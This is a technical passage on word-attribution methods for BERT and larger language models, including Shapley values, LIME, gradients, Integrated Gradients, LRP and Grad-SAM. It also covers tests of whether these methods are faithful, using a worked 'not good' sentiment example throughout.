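Deletion can also understate a word's influence. Suppose a review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", and either word alone is enough for a logit of 2. Deleting either one leaves the logit at 2, so both words get a score of 0. The overlapping feature groups in the SQuAD regression caused a milder form of the same problem.

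Scoring by deletion also requires choosing how to delete a token. Cutting it out moves all the later tokens to new positions. Another option is to replace it with a mask token or a vector of zeros. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) keeps the token in place but stops BERT's heads from attending to it. These choices can all lead to different logits, and the altered input may be unlike anything in the training data. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) use the term "value function" for the rule that specifies a model's output when some features are absent. In their view, the choice of value function is often the most consequential one in the methods described next.

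### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. Applied to text, it adds the words in every possible order and averages the change that each word makes. "Not good" has two orders:

| Order | Change from "not" | Change from "good" |
|---|---|---|
| "not", then "good" | −1 | −1 |
| "good", then "not" | −4 | +2 |
| Average | −2.5 | +0.5 |

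The averages add up to −2, the logit of the full text. For a text of N words, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)], summed over all sets S of the other words

v(S) is the model's output when only the words in S are present, and the factorial factor is the share of orders in which exactly those words come before word i. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), a paper on models that read both text and images, lists four conditions and notes that only this formula satisfies all four: the scores add up to the total, interchangeable words get equal scores, a word that never changes the output gets zero, and the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores.

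So "good" has a deletion score of −1 and a Shapley value of +0.5. They differ only because deletion assigns the whole −3 to each word, while the Shapley value assigns half to each, which leaves "good" with 2 − 1.5. The deletion score is the right one for finding out what happens when a word is removed. Someone who saw +0.5 and deleted "good" to make the review more negative would instead raise the logit from −2 to −1. But the deletion score doesn't show that "good" is a positive word that "not" has reversed.

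Three scores (−1 for "not", +2 for "good" and −3 for the pair) describe this model better than one score per word. *SPEX* (2025) searches for such interactions between words in long inputs, and points out that methods with one score per word scale well but miss them. But a 20-word sentence has 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, so a full list quickly becomes too long to read.

Exact Shapley values also require a lot of computation, because the model has to be run on every subset of the input words. A 20-word sentence has 2²⁰, or about a million, subsets. A film review of 179 tokens, the average length in Jain and Wallace's data, has about 8 × 10⁵³.

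### LIME and KernelSHAP

LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, runs the model on a sample of altered texts and fits a linear model to the results:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ

Each zᵢ is 1 if word i is present and 0 if not, and φᵢ is that word's score. In effect, LIME replaces BERT with a readable model like the SQuAD regression, but only for variations on a single text. The fit gives more weight to altered texts that are closer to the original.

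How much more weight LIME gives to texts with fewer deleted words can decide the result. Suppose LIME has all four texts from the example and multiplies a text's weight by a fixed factor for each deleted word.

| Factor per deleted word | Score of "not" | Score of "good" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (all texts count equally) | −2.5 | +0.5 |
| 1/2 | −3.0 | 0 |
| 1/10 | −3.7 | −0.7 |

The model and the texts are the same in every row, but "good" is scored as evidence for a positive verdict in the first row and against it in the last. As the factor shrinks, the scores approach the deletion scores.

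Lundberg and Lee showed in 2017 that one particular weighting turns this fit into an exact calculation of Shapley values. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (2026) gives the weight of a text that keeps k of M words as

weight = (M − 1) / [C(M, k) × k × (M − k)]

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from M. With 20 words, a text that keeps one of them gets about 49,000 times the weight of a text that keeps ten. For the empty and full texts the formula divides by zero, which means that the fit has to match those two exactly. KernelSHAP uses this weighting on a sample of the subsets, so it only approximates the Shapley values, but the number of runs is up to the user.

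Kokalj, Škrlj and colleagues (2021), in *BERT meets Shapley*, adapted KernelSHAP to BERT. Their program alters whole words before splitting the text into tokens, so a word made of several tokens gets one score. In one tweet that the model classified as negative, "hate" contributed strongly to that classification and "lol" counted slightly against it. They acknowledge that replacing hidden words at random may produce ungrammatical or unintelligible sentences.

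### The gradient at one point

A gradient method needs no altered texts. For a token with input vector eᵢ, software computes the derivative of the logit with respect to each of the vector's 768 numbers. The plain gradient method usually takes the length of this list as the score. Gradient times input multiplies it by the vector:

score = eᵢ · ∂f/∂eᵢ

In a linear model, the derivative with respect to a feature is that feature's weight, so multiplying the derivative by its value gives the feature's exact contribution. One forward pass and one backward pass are enough to score every token in a text of any length.

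In the example, if n and g can take any value between 0 and 1, the derivative for "good" is 2 − 3n. For the full text, where n = 1, this is −1, the same as the deletion score. The two scores match because the invented formula is linear in each word separately. They can differ for BERT, which isn't linear in this way.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, so the gradient method scores x at zero, although setting x to zero would lower the output from 1 to 0. Similarly, a word that has already made a classifier almost certain can get a score near zero, particularly if the gradient is taken of the probability instead of the logit.

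*XAI for Transformers* (2022) identifies attention heads and layer normalization as the main reasons gradient explanations of transformers are unreliable. BERT normalizes each token's input vector before the first layer, so doubling the vector beforehand changes almost nothing afterwards. The derivative in the vector's own direction is therefore practically zero, and so is gradient times input, for every token. Programmers can avoid this by measuring after the first normalization, or by using only the word embedding instead of the full sum that makes up the input vector. But every layer contains two more normalizations. In *AttnLRP* (2024), Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues note that a linear approximation of normalization leaves about 99% of the contribution in a constant that belongs to no input.

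### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues solved the problem of flat regions by averaging the gradient over a whole path. Their method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline input x′ and moves in a straight line to the real input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ at x′ + α(x − x′), for α from 0 to 1

In the flat example, with a baseline of 0, the derivative is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. Multiplying its average of 0.5 by the distance of 2 gives the correct change of 1. For "good", the derivative 2 − 3α falls from 2 to −1 along the path, averaging +0.5.

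Integrated Gradients sometimes matches the Shapley value, but the two can differ, for example on a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. If the inputs are 1 and 3 and the baseline is zero, Integrated Gradients gives the first input all the credit because it alone limits the output, while the Shapley value gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

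The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), except for errors from using a limited number of steps. Using 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of that value, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. When applied to a model that classifies questions, the method showed that the model treated "how many" as a sign of a numerical answer, as one would hope, but also treated "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question.

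For text, they recommend a baseline of all zeros, which matches no real text but which they argue works because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors. This baseline is awkward for BERT because, if the path scales a token's entire input vector up from zero, the model's first normalization undoes the scaling. The model then receives practically the same input 1% of the way along the path as at the end. Nearly all of the change happens right next to zero, where 300 evenly spaced steps would miss it. To avoid this, one can scale only the word's own vector and not its position vector, or start from mask tokens, as Lu and colleagues did for their influence patterns. With a mask baseline, the scores instead explain why the text gets a different logit from a row of masks.

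### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the logit and divides it among the numbers in the layer below, then divides those shares again, until it reaches the input. Each step is meant to preserve the total. For a weighted sum z = Σ xᵢwᵢ with relevance R, input i receives

Rᵢ = R × xᵢwᵢ / (z + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to a sum whose relevance is 8, they receive 6 and 2. A function with a single input, such as GELU, passes on all its relevance unchanged.

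Attention is harder because it multiplies an attention weight by a value vector, and both depend on the text. The method from *XAI for Transformers*, also known as CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants and gives all the relevance to the value vectors. It also treats the standard deviation in each normalization as a constant. Because it fixes these coefficients for a given text, the method ignores how the words affect them.

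AttnLRP splits the relevance equally between the attention weight and the value, then passes the attention weight's half back through the softmax to the queries and keys. The softmax produces equal weights even when every attention score is zero, so Achtibat and colleagues assign part of the relevance at this step to a constant. As a result, the word scores may not add up to the logit.

The choice also affects the scores for "not good". Suppose "not" determines an attention weight, "good" supplies the value, and their product produces the −3. AttnLRP splits a product's contribution equally, so "good" gets +0.5 again. CP-LRP assigns the whole −3 to the value, so "good" and "not" each get −1. If the words swapped roles, CP-LRP would give "good" +2 and "not" −4.

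You and colleagues show that AttnLRP's scores can depend on the order of multiplication. With inputs of 2, 3 and 4, the product is 24. AttnLRP gives the inputs 6, 6 and 12 if the product is computed as (2 × 3) × 4, but 12, 6 and 6 if it is computed as 2 × (3 × 4). In both cases, deletion gives each input 24 and Integrated Gradients gives each 8. Hardly anyone wants an explanation to depend on the placement of brackets, though some dependence on how the output is computed might be acceptable in a method that describes a model's internal workings.

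Achtibat and colleagues report that AttnLRP beat gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and CP-LRP in word-removal tests on the generative model LLaMa 2. However, You and colleagues found that CP-LRP agreed better with deletion in BERT-base on short film reviews. *Revisiting LRP* points out that earlier versions of LRP for Transformers ignored position information and therefore lost part of the total relevance.

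### Grad-SAM

Grad-SAM, from Barkan and colleagues' paper on explaining BERT, combines gradients with attention weights. It looks for tokens that receive a lot of attention and would raise the logit if they received more. For each head m in layer l, let Aᵢⱼ be the attention weight that token i receives from token j, and let Gᵢⱼ be the derivative of the logit with respect to that weight. The score of token i is

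rᵢ = (1 / LMN) Σ Aᵢⱼ × max(0, Gᵢⱼ), summed over all layers, heads and tokens j

L is the number of layers, M the number of heads per layer and N the number of tokens. In BERT-base, the formula averages over 12 × 12 = 144 heads. The method excludes the classification and separator tokens from the ranking. It requires only one forward and one backward pass.

To test it, Barkan and colleagues kept the highest-ranked 20% of tokens in each text (30% for IMDB), masked the rest and checked whether BERT still classified the text correctly. The tasks were short film reviews (SST), news topics (AG News), long film reviews (IMDB) and true-or-false questions about a passage (MultiRC). The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, on a scale from 0 to 1.

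| Tokens ranked by | SST | AG News | IMDB | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-SAM | .823 | .921 | .949 | .662 |
| Clipped attention gradients alone | .819 | .911 | .946 | .657 |
| Attention from the classification token | .812 | .911 | .941 | .639 |
| Attention × gradient, no clipping | .810 | .778 | .743 | .636 |
| Attention alone, all heads | .801 | .855 | .837 | .632 |
| Attention gradients alone, no clipping | .706 | .792 | .715 | .634 |
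| Plain gradient | .682 | .863 | .933 | .654 |
| No ranking (full text) | .904 | .942 | .957 | .682 |

Most of the benefit comes from clipping, which is the max(0, …) in the formula. Without it, the score falls from .921 to .778 on AG News and from .949 to .743 on IMDB, where the combination does worse than attention alone. Barkan and colleagues explain that many attention weights are close to zero but have negative gradients, and together these cancel the few large positive terms. Suppose one head gives a token a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.4, which contributes 0.2. If the other 143 heads each give it a weight of 0.01 with a gradient of −0.2, they contribute −0.286 together, so the total is −0.086 without clipping and 0.2 with it.

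This shows that clipping helps to find words that are enough to support the right answer, but not that negative gradients are noise. A method that discards them cannot identify words that count against the answer. Zero is also an arbitrary threshold, because a head can raise one attention weight only by lowering others, so a token's gradient matters only relative to those of the other tokens. If all the gradients in a row were lower by the same amount, the head would respond to changes in its scores in the same way, but clipping would remove more tokens.

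Multiplying the clipped gradients by attention adds only .003 to .010. The lead over attention from the classification token is also small, at .011 on SST and between .008 and .023 on the other tasks. Barkan and colleagues report no margins of error, so it is hard to tell whether a lead of .011 would hold up in a second training run. The figures for classification-token attention and the plain gradient follow an earlier method, FRESH, which trains additional models to select and classify snippets, so the scores are not fully comparable.

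Grad-SAM has an advantage over attention on tasks with several classes because it uses the gradient of the correct class's logit, even when BERT would choose another class. On AG News, BERT misclassifies some articles even with the full text, and for those articles Grad-SAM selects words that favor the correct class. This could account for part of Grad-SAM's .010 lead.

In a second test, Barkan and colleagues masked the 20% of tokens that each method ranked highest. On SST, accuracy fell by 19.5 points with Grad-SAM and 16.5 with classification-token attention, so Grad-SAM had found more of the words that BERT needed. On AG News, accuracy fell less with Grad-SAM (14.0 points) than with attention (17.7). The researchers nevertheless conclude that Grad-SAM outperforms the other methods.

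One of their examples shows where the difference matters. In "A great idea becomes a not great movie", Grad-SAM selected "not" and "great", and BERT still classified the sentence as negative when all other words were masked. Classification-token attention selected "becomes" and "great", and the classification changed to positive. Grad-SAM gives both "not" and "great" high scores, but the scores do not show that "not" reverses "great". Like plain attention, the method also assigns last-layer weights to the original words, even though the layers below have already mixed information between words.

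### What people run in 2026

The number of runs of the model varies enormously between methods. For a text of 20 words, with one token each, it is roughly as follows:

| Method | Runs of the model |
|---|---|
| Gradient, gradient × input, LRP, Grad-SAM | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Integrated Gradients | 20 to 300 forward and backward |
| Deletion | 21 forward |
| LIME, KernelSHAP | 1 forward for each sampled text |
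| Exact Shapley values | 1,048,576 forward |

BERT is small enough that researchers can usually run any method outside the last row of the table. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, applied LIME, a version of SHAP, plain gradients and Integrated Gradients to BERT and ModernBERT. They also used versions of the two gradient methods that multiply the result by the input. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) used SHAP, LIME and the same two gradient methods on BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, another encoder.

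The amount of computation required often determines which method is used for large generative models. These models make a new prediction for every token they write, so explaining a whole answer means repeating the calculation many times. *ABLE* (2026) chose gradient times input partly because it needs only one forward and one backward pass. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compared gradient times input with deletion and with a gradient-based approximation of Shapley values on six models. AttnLRP has a software library, LXT, with examples for LLaMA models.

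Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, compared several methods on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a Mistral model with 7 billion. They describe gradient methods as efficient. Value Zeroing measures the effect of setting a token's vectors to zero, and they describe it as computationally heavy because it needs many forward passes. Another method, ReAGent, uses RoBERTa to generate replacement words that preserve the meaning of the text, which adds computation. They also introduced Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients and attention like Grad-SAM but computes new scores for every token the model generates.

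Shapley values remain popular despite the computation they require. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) used KernelSHAP to measure how 100 adjectives in a prompt affect a model's answers. It sampled 200 combinations of adjectives for each of 285 questions, which took 57,000 runs per model and about 1.4 million runs in total. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) groups tokens into larger meaningful units before sampling so that fewer runs are needed. FastSHAP trains a second network to predict the scores directly, which reduces later computation but requires users to trust that network's predictions as well.

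Generative models also generate text partly at random, so the same altered prompt can produce a different answer each time. *llmSHAP* (2025) stores the first answer for each combination and reuses it, which preserves the mathematical guarantees of Shapley values but makes the model look more consistent than it is. Averaging several answers avoids this but requires more runs, and each run of a reasoning model includes all the text it generates before answering.

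## Testing whether word scores are faithful to the model

In "not good", the word "good" can get a score of −1 or +0.5, depending on the method. The model in that example is a one-line formula, so it is easy to see where each score comes from. BERT's calculation is far too long to follow in this way, and nobody has a list of its true influences to compare the scores with. Researchers therefore have to test the scores indirectly, and these tests also have problems.

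### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often confuse an explanation's faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning, with its plausibility, or how convincing people find it. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

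Asking people whether the highlighted words look right measures only plausibility, not faithfulness. Suppose a model uses the sender's postcode to detect complaints. A faithful method would highlight the postcode, and most readers would mark that as a mistake. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who could judge faithfulness would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation.

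Explanations can also help people make better decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because they would trust the model more when the highlighting looked sensible, even though none of the highlights would show how the model used the words.

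They also advise against tests that depend on the correct answers, since a method should explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes. The tests of Grad-SAM and of Lu and colleagues' influence patterns both depend on the correct answers.

Most remaining tests rest on assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg spell out without endorsing. One is that two models with the same predictions must reason in the same way. Wiegreffe and Pinter cast doubt on this by training a second BiLSTM to make nearly the same predictions with very different attention weights. Another is that a model reasons similarly about similar inputs if its outputs are similar. Tests that remove words assume that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently, which is false for a phrase like "not good" because "not" changes the effect of "good".

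### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Removing words is nevertheless the most common test. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, gave it a standard form, along with seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each answer. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives its predicted class for text x, and let r be the words that a method selects as important. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

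sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Comprehensiveness is how much the predicted probability falls when the selected words are removed. If those words matter, the drop should be large, so a high score is good. Sufficiency is how much the probability falls when the model receives only the selected words. If they are enough to support the prediction, the drop should be small, so a low score is good, despite the name.

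In the "not good" example, the logit of −2 corresponds to a 0.88 probability of a negative verdict. That probability is 0.12 for "good" alone and 0.73 for "not" alone. A method that selects "not" therefore gets a comprehensiveness of 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76 and a sufficiency of 0.88 − 0.73 = 0.15. A method that selects "good" gets 0.15 for comprehensiveness and 0.76 for sufficiency, so "not" scores better on both measures.

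Most methods score every word instead of selecting a few, so someone has to decide how many words to remove. DeYoung and colleagues average over several choices. They remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and compute

AOPC = (1/6) Σ [m(x) − m(x without the top k%)], summed over k = 0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 50

AOPC, short for "area over the perturbation curve", is the average drop in the model's probability as words are removed. Suppose a model gives a review a probability of 0.90, which falls to 0.88, 0.80, 0.65, 0.45 and 0.30 as more words are removed. The drops from 0.90 are 0.02, 0.10, 0.25, 0.45 and 0.60, plus zero for removing nothing, so the AOPC is 1.42 / 6, or about 0.24. The average for sufficiency is defined in the same way.

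They tried these measures on a BERT model with a BiLSTM and one attention layer on top. The table also shows how well each ranking matched the evidence people had marked, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Words ranked by | Film reviews: match with people | Compr. | Suff. | MultiRC: match with people | Compr. | Suff. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | .417 | .129 | .097 | .244 | .036 | .052 |
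| Gradient | .385 | .142 | .112 | .224 | .077 | .064 |
| LIME | .280 | .187 | .093 | .208 | .213 | −.079 |
| Random order | .259 | .058 | .330 | .186 | .029 | .081 |

Attention matched people's choices best on both datasets, but LIME did better on both measures of faithfulness. (LIME's negative sufficiency score on MultiRC means that the model was more confident with only the selected words than with the full text.) The same method can be best at both matching people's choices and faithfulness, since LIME came first on all three measures on a dataset of sentence pairs.

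However, LIME has an advantage in this test because it also works by deleting words. A gradient method measures the effect of tiny changes to the input, whereas the test uses the much larger change of deleting whole words.

The measures also have the same weakness as deletion scores when words overlap in meaning. In the review with "superb" and "wonderful", a method that selects only "superb" gets a comprehensiveness of zero, even if the model uses both words.

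### When half the words are missing

The main objection to these tests is that a text with words removed is unlike the texts the model was trained on. A BERT fine-tuned on film reviews has never processed a review with half its words missing. If its confidence drops, the missing words may have mattered, or the model may be unreliable on such unusual input.

BERT's pretraining included masks, but this only partly prepares it for these tests. Pretraining hides about 15% of the tokens, while these tests may hide all of them, and fine-tuning is likely to make the model forget how to handle masks. Comparing a method with random removal doesn't fully solve the problem either, because a method that removes all the nouns and adjectives leaves a string of words like "the" and "of", which may be less familiar to the model than text with random gaps.

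One solution is to retrain the model on texts with the words already removed, so that its training data also contains gaps. Hooker and colleagues proposed this for images in 2019 and called it ROAR, for "remove and retrain". If a method has found the important words, a model trained with those words removed should do worse than one trained with the same number of random words removed.

*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) adapted ROAR to text and introduced Recursive ROAR to fix a problem with redundant words. Suppose a model relies on "great" in the review "The movie is great. I really liked it," and a faithful method ranks that word first. After ROAR masks "great", the retrained model can learn to rely on "liked", so its accuracy stays high and the method looks unfaithful. Recursive ROAR computes new scores after each round of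 masking and retraining. The method can then rank "liked" first, in which case the next round masks it too.

They checked this on artificial data with 16 features. Only four were informative, and any one of those could replace the others. Using a linear model's weights as scores, Recursive ROAR gave the same curve as removing the four informative features first, while ordinary ROAR gave a worse one. They then tested four scoring methods on eight datasets with BiLSTMs and RoBERTa. No method was consistently the most faithful, and the results depended on the model and the task. Integrated Gradients took about 50 times as much computation as the plain gradient and was rarely worth the extra computation.

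Retraining means that the test measures a series of new models, each trained on damaged text, rather than the model someone wanted to explain. Retraining also takes a lot of computing and leaks the correct labels, presumably because the scores that determine the masks depend on those labels.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, avoid these problems by preparing the model for masks during fine-tuning. They leave half of each batch of texts intact. For each text in the other half, they draw a masking rate between 0% and 100% and mask that share of the tokens at random. The model can then handle a text with any set of words masked, so it doesn't need retraining for the test. They also compare the model's internal vectors for the masked test texts with those for ordinary masked texts to detect inputs that are still unusual, though this check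 can't prove that there are none.

They fine-tuned RoBERTa this way on 16 datasets and compared nine scoring methods. Methods that mask words were generally more faithful than gradient methods, although some gradient methods improved too. Because the test now takes little compute, one can search for the masking order that does best on it. This is a sensible way to find words the model needs, but the test is then no longer an independent check on the scores.

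This seems to be the best reply, at least for someone who can still choose how to fine-tune the model, but it doesn't help anyone who has to explain an existing model.

A gentler test masks words at random, using a word's score as the probability of keeping it (for sufficiency) or removing it (for comprehensiveness). Huang and Chan found that this favors methods with high scores overall. Suppose one method scores two words at 0.81 and 0.25, and another scores them at 0.9 and 0.5. The second method's scores are the square roots of the first's, so both methods rank the words the same way. But in the sufficiency test, the first method keeps 53% of the words on average and the second keeps 70%, so the second will probably look better. To correct for this, Huang and Chan raise each method's scores to whatever power gives all methods the same average. In this example, squaring the second method's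 scores makes the two identical. With this correction, no method was best at sufficiency on the Llama and Mistral models they tested.

Huang and Chan run the test twice, once with the original attention weights and once letting the model recompute them after a word is removed, which made a difference in the "river bank" example. Keeping the weights fixed shows what the word contributed in the original text, while recomputing them shows what the model would do without it.

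### Two versions of SHAP

Without a trusted test, researchers can at least check whether different methods agree. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) compared attention with five scoring methods on a BiLSTM and on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The five included DeepLIFT, which compares the activity inside the network with its activity on a reference input. Two others, Gradient SHAP (based on Integrated Gradients) and Deep SHAP (based on DeepLIFT), approximate Shapley values. The table gives Kendall's tau for long film reviews.

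| Methods compared | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and LIME | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| LIME and Integrated Gradients | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| Gradient SHAP and Deep SHAP | 0.70 | 0.11 |

For DistilBERT, "attention" means attention rollout. Agreement is much lower for DistilBERT than for the BiLSTM in every row except the first, where it was already low for the BiLSTM. Most of these methods define influence differently, which can explain some of their disagreement. The last row is the most worrying because the two versions of SHAP are meant to approximate the same quantity. They put 85% of word pairs in the same order for the BiLSTM but only 55% for DistilBERT, where chance would give 50%.

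Some of this disagreement may be harmless. Neely and colleagues show a short review for which most methods highlighted roughly the same words. The average tau was still only 0.01, presumably because the methods ranked the unimportant words differently. Neely and colleagues also doubt that there is a single ideal ranking. For instance, when two words contradict each other, it isn't clear which is more important.

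They conclude that researchers should stop using agreement with other methods to test attention. They recommend trying several methods and having people check whether the results match their intuition. The argument against agreement tests is convincing, but checking results against intuition goes back to measuring plausibility, which Jacovi and Goldberg had warned against two years earlier.

Even if scoring methods agreed with each other, that wouldn't prove much about whether they are faithful to the model. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) scored 116 internal features of GPT-2 Small, an early generative model, and then changed each feature to measure its actual effect. On one set of scores, SHAP and two gradient methods had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with each other, but only 0.20 to 0.28 with the size of the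 measured effects. They also did not reliably predict the direction of those effects. The study didn't test input words, but its reasoning also applies to word scores, because methods that share an approximation can also share its errors.

Tests of faithfulness also differ in how they rank explanation methods. *DocXEval* (2026), which compares these methods on models that read documents, found that AOPC and sufficiency rank them similarly, while two other measures of faithfulness correlate with none of the rest.

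### Training on random labels

Kamp and colleagues wanted a test where the right answer was known in advance, so they generated texts of 20 tokens and labeled each at random. Neither the words nor their positions could help predict the label. Some texts consisted of "table", "the" and periods in random order, some only of periods and commas, and some of different punctuation marks. They fine-tuned BERT and ModernBERT on 8,000 of these texts at a time, with ten random seeds, and applied six scoring methods to 1,000 new texts. As expected, the models predicted the labels no better than chance.

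For each text, the researchers recorded which token got the highest score. Without bias, these tokens should be spread evenly over the 20 positions and over the available words. The table shows how uneven the spread was, averaged over the six methods, on a scale from 0 (perfectly even) to 1 (as uneven as possible).

| Texts made of | Position, BERT | Position, ModernBERT | Word, BERT | Word, ModernBERT |
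|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Table", "the" and periods | .21 | .15 | .05 | .15 |
| Periods and commas | .31 | .31 | .04 | .06 |
| Different punctuation marks | .30 | .06 | .19 | .29 |

There seems to be a trade-off between the two kinds of bias. ModernBERT had the lower position bias in 13 of 18 comparisons, and BERT had the lower word bias in 15 of 18. Kamp and colleagues had speculated that ModernBERT's rotary position embeddings might reduce both.

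The plain gradient had the strongest position bias. On the periods and commas, its distance from an even spread was .53 for BERT and .66 for ModernBERT, where it mostly selected tokens near the start. LIME's distances were .23 and .07.

Some of this may reflect the model rather than error in the scores, because a model trained on random labels still computes something. For example, it may have learned to respond to the first token, even though this never helped on new texts, and a faithful method would then pick the first token. Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that their figures combine the model's bias with the method's. They can show, however, that different methods give different patterns for the same trained model, so the model can't be the only source of the patterns.

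They also suggest that a method whose choices differ most from the others' is more likely to be biased. The method furthest from the others was also the furthest from an even spread in all six comparisons for position and four of six for words. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if most methods are fairly close to an even spread, a method that is far from it will also be far from them.

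Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did not identify the plain gradient as biased. On the punctuation marks, it scored about zero on both metrics, but so did most other methods. This was probably unavoidable, because the researchers measured the change in the probability of each text's assigned label. With random labels, however strongly a token affects the prediction, it will move it toward the label about half the time and away from it the other half, so the average change is near zero.

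In a second experiment, the models had a task they could learn. Each text contained three sentences, and either all or none of them described a cause and effect. Each text's sentences appeared in all six possible orders. Both models scored above .98. Most biases were now small, but BERT's top-scoring tokens still came from the last sentence a little too often.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

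Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some failures don't depend on how well a method approximates its target. Their main theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for a baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

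Suppose a model has one input, currently 2, and the baseline is 0. Consider two possible models:

- Model A rises steadily from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 2.
- Model B rises from 0 to 2 at x = 1, then falls back to 1 at x = 2.

Because each model has only one input, a complete method has to assign that input the whole difference in output, which is 1 − 0 = 1 in both cases. But if x increases a little from 2, model A's output goes up and model B's goes down, so nobody can tell from the score alone which way the output will move.

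The theorem generalizes this to any number of inputs. It assumes that the baseline lies outside the neighborhood the user is asking about, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behavior inside the neighborhood with simple bends outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition. For any two behaviors and any rule for guessing between them from the scores,

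specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity and specificity are the rule's worst-case rates of correctly identifying each of the two behaviors, across all models with that behavior. For example, if a rule correctly identifies every rising model at least 90% of the time, it correctly identifies at least one falling model no more than 10% of the time. Ignoring the scores and guessing "rising" 90% of the time would work equally well.

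This result concerns the worst case, so the scores may still be useful for some trained networks. But Bilodeau and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost all of their experiments on tables and images. Simpler methods such as the plain gradient and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but not on the images. None of the experiments tested text models.

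The theorem rules out less than Sarpong and Commey suggest when they describe it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. The scores give the right answer when the model is linear. The gradient, which would be 0.5 for model A and −1 for model B, gives the right answer when the change is small enough. For larger changes, one can run the model on the altered inputs, although this may take many runs (about 20,000 in one of their examples, which has ten pixels).

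For words, the last option often takes much less computation. To find out what happens without "good", for example, one can delete it and run the model once more. The proof assumes inputs that can vary continuously, and Bilodeau and colleagues expect it to extend to inputs with more than a few possible values, but a word is either present or absent. The same kind of failure still occurs with words, as the Shapley value of "good" in "not good" shows.

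### Agreement and validity

A recent definition of faithfulness starts from such concrete questions. In work for the company Guide Labs, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, define it relative to a particular set of changes, such as masking words, and a tolerance ξ. They require two things:

- Agreement: the scores predict the effect of every change in the set to within ξ.
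- Validity: the model's training has prepared it for the altered inputs.

Masked fine-tuning is one way to achieve validity. Jacovi and Goldberg asked in 2020 for a way to call a method faithful enough instead of simply faithful or unfaithful, and the tolerance also provides this.

If the scores for "not good" meet the agreement condition, deleting a word with a score of −4 should raise the logit by 4, and deleting both words should change it by the sum of the changes predicted for each word.

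| Deleted | Actual change in logit | Predicted by deletion scores | Predicted by Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | +1 | +1 | −0.5 |
| "not" | +4 | +4 | +2.5 |
| Both | +2 | +5 | +2 |

Deletion scores are exact for single words but wrong by 3 for the pair, while Shapley values are exact for the pair but wrong by 1.5 for each word. No set of scores can be right in all three rows because the words interact. Deleting them one at a time changes the output by 1 and 4, but deleting both changes it by 2, not 5. The smallest possible worst-case error is 1, which is the error in every row when "good" scores 0 and "not" scores −3. (LIME happens to produce these scores when it halves a text's weight for each deleted word.) So for this model and these changes, no method that gives each word one score can be faithful with a tolerance below 1, however much computing it uses.

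### Are larger models harder to explain?

The few direct comparisons don't show word scores becoming less faithful as models grow, which we would expect if the number of parameters were the main obstacle. Heyen and colleagues (2024) applied LIME to four versions of the encoder DeBERTaV3, with 22 to 304 million parameters. According to Kamp and colleagues, Heyen's team found that explanations of the larger models were more faithful but no more plausible. Comprehensiveness did not fit this pattern, though other measures did, so the result depends on the measure used.

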